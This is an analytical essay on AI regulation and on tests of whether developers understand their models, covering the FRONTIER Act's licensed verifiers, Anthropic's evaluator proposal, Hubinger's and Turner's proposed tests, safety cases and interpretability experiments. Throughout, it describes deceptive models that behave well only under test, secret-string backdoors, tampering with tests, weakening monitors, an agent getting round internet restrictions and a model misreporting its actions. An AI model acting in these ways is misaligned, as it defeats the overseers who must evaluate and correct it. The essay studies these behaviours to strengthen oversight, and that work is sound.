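An independent verification organization (IVO), which the government licenses and the developer hires, makes the outside judgement. To get a licence, an applicant must submit a plan with the benchmarks, metrics and methods it intends to use, and a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, must find every element adequate. Congress would therefore state the goal in words, and the IVOs would define the tests and numerical measures for it.

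Suppose the coding developer is very large, and its IVO finds that the probe for test tampering flags only 60% of known cases. The IVO judges this too weak to protect the monitoring programs and recommends that people review every change the model makes to them. The developer has 14 days to describe its response, and the IVO then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether the response is adequate. The Under Secretary receives the assessment and, later, the opinion. The IVO must report at least every six months, and within seven days if it concludes that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds. The detection rate would therefore have a good chance of reaching the federal regulator, though it might never appear in a California filing.

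The IVO's licence depends partly on results. The Under Secretary must revoke it if models that the IVO verified turn out not to have acceptable mitigation. The IVO can escape this only by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer's failure to act was to blame. It also loses the licence if:

- its plan is materially misleading or inaccurate
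- it departs from the plan in a way that seriously impairs its work
- a change compromises its independence from the AI industry
- new technology makes its methods obsolete
- it fails to meet its other duties under the bill.

The ground about obsolete methods addresses Anthropic's earlier objection to rigid standards. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the independent verification model, praises the bill for setting one public standard without fixing a testing method in statute.

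This design relies heavily on the threat of revoking an IVO's licence, because the developer chooses and pays its IVO. The bill also protects an IVO from lawsuits over catastrophes, except where its wilful misconduct causes death or serious physical injury. Revocation works best where failures are common enough to expose bad IVOs, but catastrophes are rare, so a lenient IVO might keep its licence and clients for years. The Under Secretary can reduce this problem by ordering extra assessments to reproduce an IVO's findings, provided the office has people who can judge them.

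The developer faces less pressure than the verifier. The bill would fine it up to $1 million a day for failing to hire an IVO, withholding access or missing a required report, but not expressly for a poor assessment or for declining the recommended changes. The developer would have to publish a redacted copy of the assessment, which could embarrass it. If the danger is imminent, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the model, including its use inside the company. The bill provides little between publication and an emergency order. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act requires results to be measured but does not clearly make a bad result an offence, so it falls short of a full performance standard. Fathom, which supports the bill, asked for tools to close gaps "early, rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

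### Where the bill stands

By September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no action since the bill's referral to two House committees. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined package could be ready for a floor vote in December. Democrats then won both chambers of Congress, and on 19 November Trahan outlined a revised version. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026), the revision would expand independent verification and let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards. The power to order corrections would close much of the gap Fathom identified.

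Trahan may have to proceed without her co-author. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Any bill that hasn't passed by the time the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027 lapses and must be reintroduced.

The revision also changes what states could do. The July text would bar them from placing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, which would probably rule out a state duty to publish the detection rates of probes. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that federal law would be a minimum standard under Trahan's version, so more protective state laws would remain in force, but that she had not yet released the full text.

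Preemption had already divided people who liked the rest of the proposal. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the June draft on which the bill was based the best federal framework yet proposed, but harmful on balance because it overrode so much state law. After the sponsors narrowed the preemption provision, a statement from Trahan's office, reproduced by Capitol Releases, quoted him calling the July bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", though he still saw flaws.

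### Anthropic's proposal and Amodei's change of position

By June 2026 Amodei no longer thought disclosure was enough. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* reports on an essay in which he called for "more serious and binding regulation". He wanted mandatory testing and auditing of frontier models, as with cars, aircraft and drugs, and he wanted the government to block or reverse the release of models that didn't meet high safety standards. His main reason was that AI was advancing very fast while legislation moved slowly. He expected biological risks and serious risks from autonomous AI to follow soon after Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model.

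He did not base this argument on any advance in interpretability. His 2025 objection, that nobody knew what a law on interpretability should require, therefore still stands. The new proposal avoids it by judging the model's risk instead of the quality of the explanation. Axios expected the plan to revive accusations that Anthropic wants strict rules to protect its position.

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) argues that transparency "alone is not sufficient", and neither is self-assessment. Under the proposal, within six months of enactment, a covered developer would have to start engaging an independent evaluator with no financial interest in the developer. The evaluator would get the unredacted risk report, the system cards and access to the developer's most capable models, and could question the company. It would then publish a review of the report's information, reasoning and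 redactions, including any disagreement with the developer's overall view of the risk.

Anthropic offers several options for enforcement. In one of them, a government agency could act on four violations:

1. The developer has not completed and published the required system cards, risk reports or independent evaluation.
2. The evaluator was not sufficiently disinterested or qualified.
3. The evaluator lacked the time or access for a proper evaluation.
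4. The developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found that its deployed models pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with safeguards.

The agency could then seek fines, a ban on deploying further covered models until the developer corrects the violation, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Of the four violations, only the fourth concerns the result rather than the process, and Anthropic doesn't define "significant". To prevent overreach, Anthropic suggests that the agency might be barred from acting on its own assessment of risk, or might have to go to court for any remedy.

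This option handles uncertainty differently from the FRONTIER Act. Suppose the coding developer's evaluator cannot tell whether the model would weaken monitoring programs when nobody is checking. Under Anthropic's fourth violation, the agency could act only if the evaluator lacked time or access, because nobody has found a significant risk. An IVO has to assess whether mitigation is adequate, and could treat that uncertainty as a deficiency. Interpretability would be more useful to the developer under an IVO, because evidence about the model's internals might resolve a doubt that counted against the developer. Under the fourth violation, the doubt does not hurt the developer, and further research might reveal a problem.

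Anthropic also recognises that companies may look for the most lenient evaluator. It suggests that agencies could rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to developers, particularly in high-stakes cases. The FRONTIER Act lets developers choose their own IVO.

### Who would do the measuring

The staffing figures in this table for the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's proposal are rough estimates.

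| Text | Who sets the level | Who measures it | Access and staff | Can a company comply without interpretability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, explanation duties | Nobody yet; harmonised standards might | The developer, then national authorities | Documents, data and sometimes source code; inspectors and a few data scientists | Yes |
| US credit law | The regulation's commentary, through reference methods | The lender, then examiners and courts | The scoring model and a sample of files; a small team of examiners | Yes, most easily with a simple scoring formula |
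| EU Code of Practice | The developer, under the AI Office's eye | The developer, usually with external evaluators | Model access and specialist evaluation teams | Yes, until it becomes state of the art |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | The developer's framework, above a federal minimum | An independent auditor | Unredacted records, staff and systems; four people for three months | Yes, unless the framework promises it |
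| FRONTIER Act, adequacy assessment | Congress in words, the IVO in numbers | The licensed IVO | The same access on a continuing basis; about 15 people | Yes, unless the IVO insists on it |
| Anthropic's proposal | The evaluator, who interprets "significant risk" | The evaluator; the agency acts on the findings | Unredacted reports and model access; perhaps ten people | Yes |

The figure of 15 is based on an assumed team of two specialists for each of four risk areas (biological, cyber, loss of control and automated research), two people who check governance, two engineers, two interpretability researchers and a lead partner who signs the report. If five of the eight developers in the earlier estimate were very large, their IVOs would need 75 people in total, in addition to the compliance auditors.

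The government would need fewer people, but it would need them soon. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), the Under Secretary has 180 days to write three sets of rules. If five people worked on each set, that would take 7.5 person-years in the first half-year. Vetting four would-be IVOs at one person-year each would bring the first-year total to nearly 12. Once assessments begin, reviewing ten six-monthly reports at 12 person-weeks each would occupy about three officials. Reproducing one important finding per developer each year might take five more, and handling the disclosure filings another four or five. These figures are as rough as the earlier ones, but the office would be well over twice the size of one that only receives disclosures, and most of its staff would need technical skills.

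A common criticism is that the bill barely provides for this office. It creates the post of Under Secretary in a single definition, and the Secretary of Commerce fills the post, apparently without Senate confirmation. The bill includes no budget or special hiring powers, and the fees it lets the office collect from large developers cover only the cost of keeping a register of them.

The June draft, the Great American AI Act, was more generous. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, it would have given the work to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an existing body in the Commerce Department. It would have authorised $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029 and let CAISI pay technical experts above the normal federal scale. Pay may matter more than the total budget, because AI companies and the IVOs themselves want to hire the people who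 can judge an IVO's methods. Even at $500,000 each, including computing, 13 officials would cost only $6.5 million a year. Trahan's November revisions would set up an Office of AI Security within the Commerce Department.

The June draft was also the only one of these American proposals to mention interpretability by name. It listed interpretability among the subjects for which CAISI would develop voluntary guidelines and standards, and among the topics for federal prize competitions. But CAISI would also have licensed the IVOs, so the IVOs could have included a good standard for testing explanations in their plans, making it binding in practice on the developers they assessed. The FRONTIER Act moves licensing to the Under Secretary and doesn't mention CAISI, which makes this less likely.

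Even a well-funded office would have few established methods to draw on. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) critiques a proposed federal framework, pointing out that the framework's main requirements rely on evaluation methods, metrics for loss of control and certified assessors that don't yet exist. The institute expects these to take years to build. Anthropic also accepts that no mature system of independent evaluation exists.

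The FRONTIER Act's timetable allows some of that time. Rulemaking would take six months, and licensing the first IVO perhaps three more. A very large developer would then have a year to hire one, and the first report could take another six months. If Congress passed the bill in July 2027, the first mandatory assessment might not arrive until October 2029.

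## Proposed tests of whether a developer understands its model

An evaluator could apply the FRONTIER Act's risk test, or Anthropic's, without finding out whether the developer understands its model. In *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (2023), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposed testing that understanding. His *understanding-based evaluation* would examine whether a developer knows what sort of model its training produced, and why. Nobody had a working test of this kind, and Hubinger found a flaw in each candidate he considered. Safety cases, which OpenAI began to adopt in 2026, instead let the developer choose its own argument that the model is safe and require the developer to justify it.

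### Why behavioural tests may fail

Hubinger worries most about a deceptive model, which has an aim its developer did not intend and behaves well whenever it detects a test. Testers have to outwit a capable adversary to catch it. Preventing the deception from arising during training may not involve an adversary, so producing a safe model could be easier than checking that a given model is safe. If a law made behavioural tests the standard, companies would work to pass them and have little reason to work on preventing deception.

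Hubinger's follow-up, *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023), distinguishes capability evaluations, which measure whether a model could do something if it tried, from alignment evaluations, which measure when it would try. For the coding model, a capability evaluation might test whether it can weaken a monitoring program unnoticed, and an alignment evaluation might test whether it does so when it has the chance.

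Testers can counter a model that hides a capability by training it on the task itself, which corrects the model whenever it does worse than it could. Hubinger expects this to stay reliable until models are well beyond human ability, provided the testers have worked examples to train on. If they can only score the model's own attempts, the model might never attempt the successful action, and the training would have nothing to reward. This method does not help with alignment, because a deceptive model already behaves as the testers want and so makes no error for training to correct.

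Searching for the bad behaviour may not work either. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number whose two prime factors nobody has found. A model could behave well unless its input contained those factors. It could check them by multiplying, but no tester could supply them. Hubinger credits this example to Paul Christiano, a fellow alignment researcher. It is artificial, but a more realistic model could behave as if it were being tested until its input contained evidence that testers would struggle to fake.

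How much this matters depends on how likely such deception is, and researchers disagree. Hubinger thought it quite likely, and argued that even people who thought it less likely should avoid writing ordinary behavioural tests into regulation. More recent evidence doesn't settle the question. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model wasn't always honest with users about what it had done (Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, 2026). OpenAI found that dishonesty through internal tests, but an honest model and one that lies only outside tests would both pass them. Hubinger would still keep behavioural tests, partly because they might catch the first deceptive model and let researchers study it.

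### What a good standard would need

Hubinger would tie the required level of understanding to the results of capability tests. A model that couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried is safe enough whatever its aims, so capability tests are sufficient at first. As models improve, that argument no longer holds and the developer has to show more. Hubinger doesn't define the levels of understanding. For the coding developer, a regulator might require nothing extra while the model can only complete single functions. Once the model can manage whole projects, the developer would have to explain why the model edits tests. Once it can write monitoring software, the developer would need evidence that the model won't weaken a safeguard.

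Hubinger argues that the standard should be largely neutral between methods, because techniques may change substantially and because people will accept a standard more readily if it doesn't impose a particular method. He says he isn't asking for a standard based on mechanistic interpretability, the study of features and circuits. A developer could instead offer a *training rationale*, an argument that its training process would produce a safe kind of model. The developer of a coding model, for example, might show that its training never rewarded a solution that altered the tests.

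This makes his proposal a performance standard for understanding in general, with interpretability as one way to gain that understanding. It partly avoids the objection that an explanation standard is really a prescriptive rule. In practice, though, it may leave little room for other methods. In the follow-up he wrote that evaluating alignment would probably require "mechanistic" evaluations, and he gave the example of using mechanistic interpretability throughout training to make sure the model never becomes deceptive.

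His other criterion is that the required understanding must be enough to catch dangerous failures. This is harder to meet, because he doubted anyone had yet understood a model that well. Without a successful example, a regulator can't tell where to set the pass mark. In a later comment he added that the test should concern the worst case rather than the average over a narrow set of inputs. A developer could understand its model's ordinary behaviour very well and still miss a rare input that causes a disaster.

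### Three candidates that test explanations and tools

*Causal scrubbing*, a method from the research group Redwood Research, tests an explanation of a model's behaviour. Researchers state which parts of the network matter for the behaviour and what information each part carries. They then replace everything the explanation treats as irrelevant with activations from other inputs. The explanation passes if the behaviour persists. For example, the coding developer might claim that 40 internal dimensions produce test editing, replace the activations in the rest, and check whether the model still edits tests in about 12% of tasks.

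Hubinger objected that a developer could claim that the whole model matters for every behaviour, which would leave nothing to scramble and let the explanation pass perfectly. In his terms, the method guarantees that an explanation is sufficient but not that each part of it is necessary. A reply to his post described Redwood's experiments with a penalty for large explanations. Suppose an explanation's score is the percentage of the behaviour it preserves, minus 0.01 points for each dimension it includes. An explanation that includes all 4,000 dimensions and preserves 100% would score 60, while one that includes 40 and preserves 90% would score 89.6. Redwood also wanted explanations to withstand an adversary who tries to change the result by adding back parts that the explanation excluded as unimportant.

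The penalty solves the problem of the trivial explanation, but a regulator would have to choose its size, and a developer could then adjust its explanation to suit that choice. Causal scrubbing requires explanations to take a particular form, which conflicts with neutrality between methods. It also needs a set of inputs to average over. Hubinger suggests the entire training distribution, but is not sure that this would protect against a rare failure.

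In an *auditing game*, one team plants a flaw in a model and other teams try to find it. Hubinger thinks such games evaluate interpretability tools rather than anyone's understanding of a particular model. A team that finds planted flaws in ten practice models has shown that its tools work on those ten. But it might not have used the tools on the model it is about to release, or that model might have a kind of flaw that nobody planted. He would still accept the games as part of an evaluation, to show that a tool is robust.

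He later suggested a test in which outside testers find a failure and the developer tries to get rid of it solely by removing training data. A developer can often suppress a failure by training on corrected examples, without knowing where it came from, but to remove it by deletion, the developer has to know what the model learned from which data. The coding developer might delete 3,000 examples in which a programmer changed the tests, retrain the model, and measure whether the 12% falls.

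Retraining a frontier model for each failure is too expensive. Hubinger accepted this and hoped for a cheap approximation, but he didn't have one. He was also unsure whether passing the test would be necessary or sufficient for understanding. A regulator would also need to limit how much training data the developer may delete. If the developer removed every example that contained a test file, the model might stop cheating but also lose its ability to work with tests, and nobody would have learned why it cheated.

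### Predicting the model's next word

A developer that understands its model should be able to predict what the model will do. In 2023 Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, proposed a test of this with a numerical pass mark. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next *token*, a word or part of a word. For each attempt at the test, a government would supply hundreds of new, varied prompts, and the developer would have to predict these probabilities without running the model. The developer could use other AI systems to help only if it could predict their outputs to the same standard.

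The regulator would then measure how far the predictions were from the actual probabilities, on a logarithmic scale, and average the result:

E = (1/n) Σ |ln(predicted probabilityᵢ / actual probabilityᵢ)|

One of Turner's sample prompts is "In the year 2042, humans finally". Suppose the model gives "unlocked" a probability of 0.040 and "achieved" a probability of 0.015, while the developer predicted 0.050 and 0.010.

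| Next token | Actual | Predicted | Absolute log error |
|---|---|---|---|
| "unlocked" | 0.040 | 0.050 | 0.22 |
| "achieved" | 0.015 | 0.010 | 0.41 |
| Mean | | | 0.31 |

A mean error of 0.31 means the predictions are typically off by a factor of about 1.37. The developer would pass if the tolerance were 0.5 (a factor of 1.65) and fail if it were 0.2 (a factor of 1.22). Both tolerances are invented, because Turner proposed a fixed tolerance but didn't specify its value. He suggested that regulators could start with a loose tolerance and tighten it over time.

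Turner thought that passing the test would probably take serious effort even for a two-layer model with 6.3 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than a frontier model. He accepted that a strict version of the test might stop anyone from training new frontier models for a long time, and thought that would be good.

Hubinger objected that developers can pass prediction tests without the right kind of understanding. To predict a language model's output, they would mostly study the text it learned from, which reveals little about how the model works or when it might act against its users. They could also train another, similar model and see what it does, though Turner's restriction on helper systems addresses that shortcut. Turner replied that text statistics would help only up to a point, and that very accurate predictions would require people to work out much of the model's internal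 algorithm. But nobody can test the cases that matter most, and Turner conceded that success on ordinary prompts did not guarantee success in those cases.

Commenters found ways to rig the test. One uses a *bigram table*, which lists how often each word follows another in ordinary text. During training, a developer could push the model's outputs towards the table, just enough for the table to predict them within the test's tolerance. The model would probably lose some quality, but the developer would pass by understanding only the table.

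In a more worrying trick, the developer trains the model to give simple, predictable answers unless the prompt begins with a secret string of characters. Government officials don't have the string, so they test only the simple behaviour, much as Volkswagen's cars behaved differently during emissions tests. This requires deliberate fraud, but a deceptive model could create the same problem without the developer's knowledge.

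Averaging can also hide a serious error. If a developer's error is 0.2 on 499 prompts and 5 on one other, the mean is about 0.21, well within a tolerance of 0.5. But the prediction for that prompt is wrong by a factor of nearly 150, and it may be the prompt on which the model attempts sabotage. Turner allowed for giving extra weight to important prompts, such as those that turn the model into an autonomous agent, but the regulator has to know in advance which prompts are important.

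Turner first presented the test as sufficient for deploying a powerful model. He withdrew that claim in June 2023, after discussion with Hubinger and others, and recommended prediction as one test among several. In March 2024 he stopped endorsing the proposal because much of the case for it rested on the danger of deceptive alignment, which he no longer believed in.

His discussion with Hubinger may have produced a better version. The regulator could edit the model's activations, for example by switching off a component, and make the developer predict the result. Turner pointed out that text statistics would not be enough to predict it. For the coding model, an outside analyst might choose a component and ask how switching it off would change the rate of test editing. If the developer predicts a fall from 12% to 3% and the analyst measures 4%, the developer evidently knows something about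 the mechanism. If the analyst measures 11%, the claimed explanation is probably wrong. This is much easier than predicting every token, and it tests the behaviour that the regulator cares about. It still wouldn't cover the worst case, and it requires interpretability or something close to it, so Hubinger's training rationales would count for less.

### Safety cases: the developer chooses the argument

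A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to safety-critical industries. A safety case shifts the burden of proof to the developer, who has to show that the system is safe instead of waiting for someone to find a danger. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies this to both development and deployment, so a developer might need to make its case before training a model as well as before selling it.

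A law requiring developers to produce an adequate safety case would set a performance standard for a model's safety. Whether the developer would also have to understand the model depends on the argument it uses in the safety case. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) breaks the risk of scheming into three factors. "Scheming" here means that a model covertly and strategically pursues aims its developer did not intend.

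P(unacceptable outcome) = P(model can scheme) × P(it will scheme, if it can) × P(unacceptable outcome, if it schemes)

If the factors were 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02, the risk would be 0.001. Interpretability could help most directly with the middle factor, for example by showing whether the model tries to distinguish staged temptations from real opportunities. Evidence that reduced this factor to 0.05 would halve the risk. But better containment that reduced the last factor to 0.01 would also halve it, without requiring the developer to understand anything new about the model. Balesni and colleagues think the science of alignment is "too nascent" for a safety case to rest mainly on the middle factor, so they rely mostly on the other two. They also warn that actual numbers would very likely be miscalibrated.

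### A safety case built on interpretability

In 2024 Anthropic published three sketches of safety cases for a future model that might be able to sabotage its developer's work, behave differently when tested or undermine oversight. The sketches are not company policy, and all the evidence in them is hypothetical. The one that relies on interpretability gives the most detailed picture available of what a developer might have to prove.

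The hypothetical developer trains sparse autoencoders on every layer of the model and searches the resulting features for concepts such as deception and harmful plans. A weaker, trusted AI model labels the features, and people review the suspicious ones. The developer then monitors these features whenever anyone uses the model. If a high-concern feature activates, the session ends. If that happens more than a handful of times, the developer withdraws the model and returns to a weaker one.

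To check whether the model hides abilities or motives during tests, the developer adjusts features connected with truth so that the model acts as if nobody were watching. If it then scores much higher on a test of dangerous skills, it was probably hiding some of its ability before.

Most of the work goes into showing that these methods detect what they should. The developer takes three *model organisms*, models that researchers have trained to misbehave. The suspicious features must activate every time these models misbehave and stay inactive in harmless situations, and switching the features off must stop the misbehaviour. Finally, a red team with full knowledge of the methods, but not of the particular features, builds new misbehaving models, and a blue team must detect all of them.

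The developer also needs some assurance that it hasn't missed a feature. The sketch uses backdoors, hidden behaviours that an attacker plants through the training data, to estimate how much of that data the autoencoder needs. If it takes 250 examples to plant a backdoor, and the autoencoder needs to see a pattern 25 times to learn it, the developer should train the autoencoder on at least a tenth of the data, and somewhat more to allow for chance. A deliberate backdoor should need fewer examples than misbehaviour that arises naturally, so a method that can find backdoors should also find natural misbehaviour.

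Anthropic lists many weaknesses. A feature for harmful plans might activate whenever the model writes about Voldemort. The model's representations might shift over a long task, so that the monitored features no longer capture its reasoning. Real misbehaviour might work differently from misbehaviour in the model organisms. Nobody knows what should count as a win for the blue team either. A team that loses one round, improves its methods and wins every later round may only have adapted to the red team's habits. The post concludes that none of the three sketches fully succeeds.

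In the sketch, the developer never uses the monitored features in training, because the model might then learn to avoid triggering them while still misbehaving. A law that set a maximum rate of alarms would give developers a reason to train on those features, unless it also prohibited doing so.

The other two sketches show what a developer could argue without interpretability. In one, the developer assumes that the model may be hostile and limits the harm through restricted uses, a trusted monitor and staged temptations. This argument bounds the probability of catastrophe given a hostile model, whatever the reason for its hostility. In the other, the developer studies whether a stage of training could have made the model malign, an approach that resembles Hubinger's training rationale. A regulator that accepted any sound safety case would have to accept all three kinds of argument, including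 the one that treats the model as a black box.

### Declaring the assumptions

Every safety case depends on assumptions, and a developer could leave the weakest ones unstated. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) propose requiring developers to publish the assumptions behind their evaluations and justify each one, with outside experts reviewing the justifications. The law could require development to stop if the experts found the justifications inadequate, as it could if the evaluations revealed an unacceptable danger.

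Barnett and Thiergart identify three main assumptions behind tests of an existing model. The evaluators must have thought of all the relevant ways the model could do harm. Any model capable of the dangerous task must also succeed at the simpler task that stands in for it. And the tests must draw out the model's full abilities. The coding developer would therefore have to explain why the model's failure on invented sabotage exercises shows that it couldn't sabotage real monitoring software. Barnett and Thiergart list seven more assumptions for forecasts about future models, including that warning signs will appear early enough to act on.

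This would turn a disclosure rule into something close to a performance standard, because the reviewers could reject a truthful report. It would also be very strict. Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify the assumptions about misuse by people, but that it is unclear how anyone could justify several of the assumptions about models acting on their own. Taken literally, the rule might stop most frontier development once autonomous harm became a serious possibility. That is a coherent position, but a government unwilling to stop development would be under pressure to accept weak justifications.

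### OpenAI's plan for training runs

Safety cases moved from theory into company practice in 2026. On 28 September, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions. Shortly before, it had paused training of its most capable models because an agent had got round its internet restrictions. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

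OpenAI's guidelines cover alignment, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (2026) reports that, under the guidelines, developers should track whether models recognise when they are being tested, and should set thresholds that would block further progress. Automated graders shouldn't see a model's written reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to hide it. The guidelines apply only to training, not to internal or external use. According to Mowshowitz, they also say that senior leaders should approve training runs, staff should record dissent, and investigators should find the root cause of any misalignment incident.

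The root-cause investigation resembles another of Hubinger's suggestions. He thought that if AI progressed slowly enough, it might be acceptable to test understanding after failures, by requiring developers to explain exactly why each one occurred. A developer that had explained all its past failures might understand enough to prevent a catastrophic one. This test would use real failures, but it would come too late if the first serious failure were irreversible. An investigator would also need to check each explanation, perhaps by changing the supposed cause and seeing whether the failure stops.

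Mowshowitz considers the full list a good aspiration and far better than current practice, but doubts that completing it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He is wary of lists of known risks and would count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard blocked it. A safety case is supposed to show that the items together make the model safe, and a developer could complete every item without showing this.

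OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported by November that the company had introduced safety cases and required an internal safety review before a model could advance to the next stage. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) describes agreements that the company also signed with four outside assessors on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to examine four claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting their developers and that any reasoning behind such subversion would be detectable. Another, Goodfire, will use interpretability to study training runs. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

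### How the tests compare

| Test | What it measures | Who could run it | How a developer could pass without understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal scrubbing | Whether the named parts are enough to produce a behaviour | The developer, or an analyst with access to activations | Name the whole network |
| Auditing game | Whether a team's tools find planted flaws | Independent teams with a supply of altered models | Do well on practice models and never study the real one |
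| Removing training data | Whether the developer can trace a behaviour to its source | The developer, or someone with its data and computing power | Delete far more data than necessary |
| Next-token prediction | The accuracy of forecasts on ordinary prompts | Officials with secret prompts | Make the model imitate a bigram table, or hide behaviour behind a secret string |
| Prediction after internal edits | Knowledge of what particular parts do | An analyst with access to activations | Try out the likely edits beforehand |
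| Explanation after a failure | Whether the developer can find the cause | An investigator with the logs and the model | Offer a plausible story that nobody tests |
| Safety case | Whether the argument and evidence support a claim of safety | Specialist reviewers with extensive access | Rely on containment |

The last entry isn't necessarily cheating, since containment that works can make a model safe.

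The prediction tests would need the fewest officials, because the developer does the difficult work and the regulator mainly compares numbers. Officials would have to supervise the predictions in person, though, since anyone with a copy of the model could run it instead of predicting what it would do. Safety cases need many more people. Anthropic expects that a full case could easily run to hundreds of pages. If a reviewer can check ten pages a day, a 300-page case takes 30 working days. The 40 frontier releases a year assumed earlier would then occupy between five and six full-time reviewers, not counting time spent repeating experiments.

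## Experiments on whether interpretability can meet a fixed standard

To set a standard for explanations, a regulator needs to know what researchers can achieve now. Some experiments test whether different analyses of the same model produce the same explanation. In others, researchers plant a known flaw in a model and count how often investigators find it. The results so far give little support to a standard based on describing a mechanism, and rather more to one based on measuring how a model's behaviour changes when someone intervenes on it.

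### Whether two analysts reach the same explanation

Suppose a supplier uses a circuit to explain its model in the technical documentation that the EU AI Act requires. If a second analyst with the same model and software would give a different description, the authorities can't rely on either one. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) tested for this problem in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, using a standard exercise in circuit research in which the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

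Mahale repeated the analysis thousands of times instead of recruiting analysts. The runs used different combinations of seven choices that any analyst has to make, with every option taken from published work. Each search picked a circuit out of the 32,491 connections between the model's components. A fixed program then turned the circuit into a statement for the documentation, which classifies the behaviour as arising mainly in the early, middle or late layers and the circuit as sparse, moderate or distributed. Mahale committed to the plan before running the main analysis.

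The plan contained 18,480 combinations. One of the seven search objectives crashed on the software's standard task, which left 15,840. In 8,279 of those, no circuit met the required threshold. The other 7,561 produced a statement.

Mahale summarises the disagreement with two numbers. The *flip rate* is the probability that two analyses picked at random give different statements. The *modal share* is the share of analyses that give the most common statement. Suppose ten analysts study why the coding model edits its tests, and five point to the early layers, three to the late layers and two to the middle. Counting each pair in both orders, 5 × 4 + 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 28 of the 10 × 9 = 90 pairs agree, so the flip rate is 62/90, or about 69%. The modal share is 5/10, or 50%.

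Flip rate = 1 − 28/90 = 0.69

Modal share = 5/10 = 0.5

Under Mahale's filing criterion, a developer may file an explanation only if the modal share is at least 1 − α, where α is the tolerance for disagreement. Even the loosest tolerance in the study, 20%, requires a modal share of at least 80%, so the ten analysts would fail.

GPT-2 small also failed. The flip rate was 73.2%. The most common statement, which placed the behaviour in the early layers, had a share of only 41.1%, and the second most common, which placed it in the late layers, had 28.5%. Simpler statements did better but still fell short. The simplest explanation for a person affected by a decision had only two possible versions, and the more common one had a share of 72.9%.

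### What fixing the choices would change

A standard could dictate some of the choices. Mahale calculated how often the statements would still differ if every analyst made one of the seven choices the same way.

| Choice | What the analyst decides | Remaining flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation metric | How to score a circuit against the full model | 59.4% |
| Ablation method | What to put in place of the parts left out | 70.1% |
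| Search objective | What the search tries to preserve | 70.2% |
| Threshold | How well the circuit has to score | 70.7% |
| Corrupted prompts | Which altered prompts to compare with | 70.9% |
| Prompt wording | Which version of the exercise to use | 72.3% |
| Random seed | Which prompts to sample | 73.1% |

Circuit size matters more than any of these. Analysts set it only indirectly, through their other choices, and it ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the flip rate fell to 27.5%. It was 27.1% when the statement also left out size and named only the layers.

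Part of this improvement is uninformative. Every analysis gave the same statement at 5,000 connections, and likewise at 10,000, but randomly chosen connections also give a single statement at those sizes because they touch every component in the model. At 10 connections, the most common size, the flip rate was still 45%. Only three statements occurred at that size, so the modal share was at most about 71%.

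The circuits do contain some information. At equal size, random circuits had a flip rate of 42.3%, compared with 27.5% for the real ones. Without the control for size, the comparison reverses, with 67.7% for random circuits and 73.2% for real ones. Mahale warns against using those figures to claim that circuit research is worse than chance, as a hostile reader could.

This result comes from one preprint by one author, who tested one small model on one task. Discarding some analyses also skewed the sample toward one of the four evaluation metrics, which just over half of the remaining analyses use. Mahale planned a replication on another small model, Pythia-160m, but had not run it when the preprint appeared. The flip rate for a frontier model could be higher or lower than 73%.

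The criterion may be more useful than the number because a regulator could apply it without deciding which analysis was right. The developer would list the choices that a competent analyst could defend, publish the program that turns circuits into statements, and report the modal share. However, a developer could pass by listing very few choices or by making the statement vague. "Several layers contribute to this behaviour" would probably score 100%. To prevent this, someone other than the developer would have to set the list, and the statement would have to be specific enough that random circuits of the same size usually failed to produce it. Even then, analysts who share a mistaken method could agree on a wrong answer.

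### More than one correct explanation

Some of the disagreement may not be due to error. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and kept the networks small enough to check every possible circuit. In one network, 85 circuits reproduced the behaviour perfectly, and each had on average 535.8 valid interpretations as a set of logic gates. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit explanations per network from 38 to 910,000.

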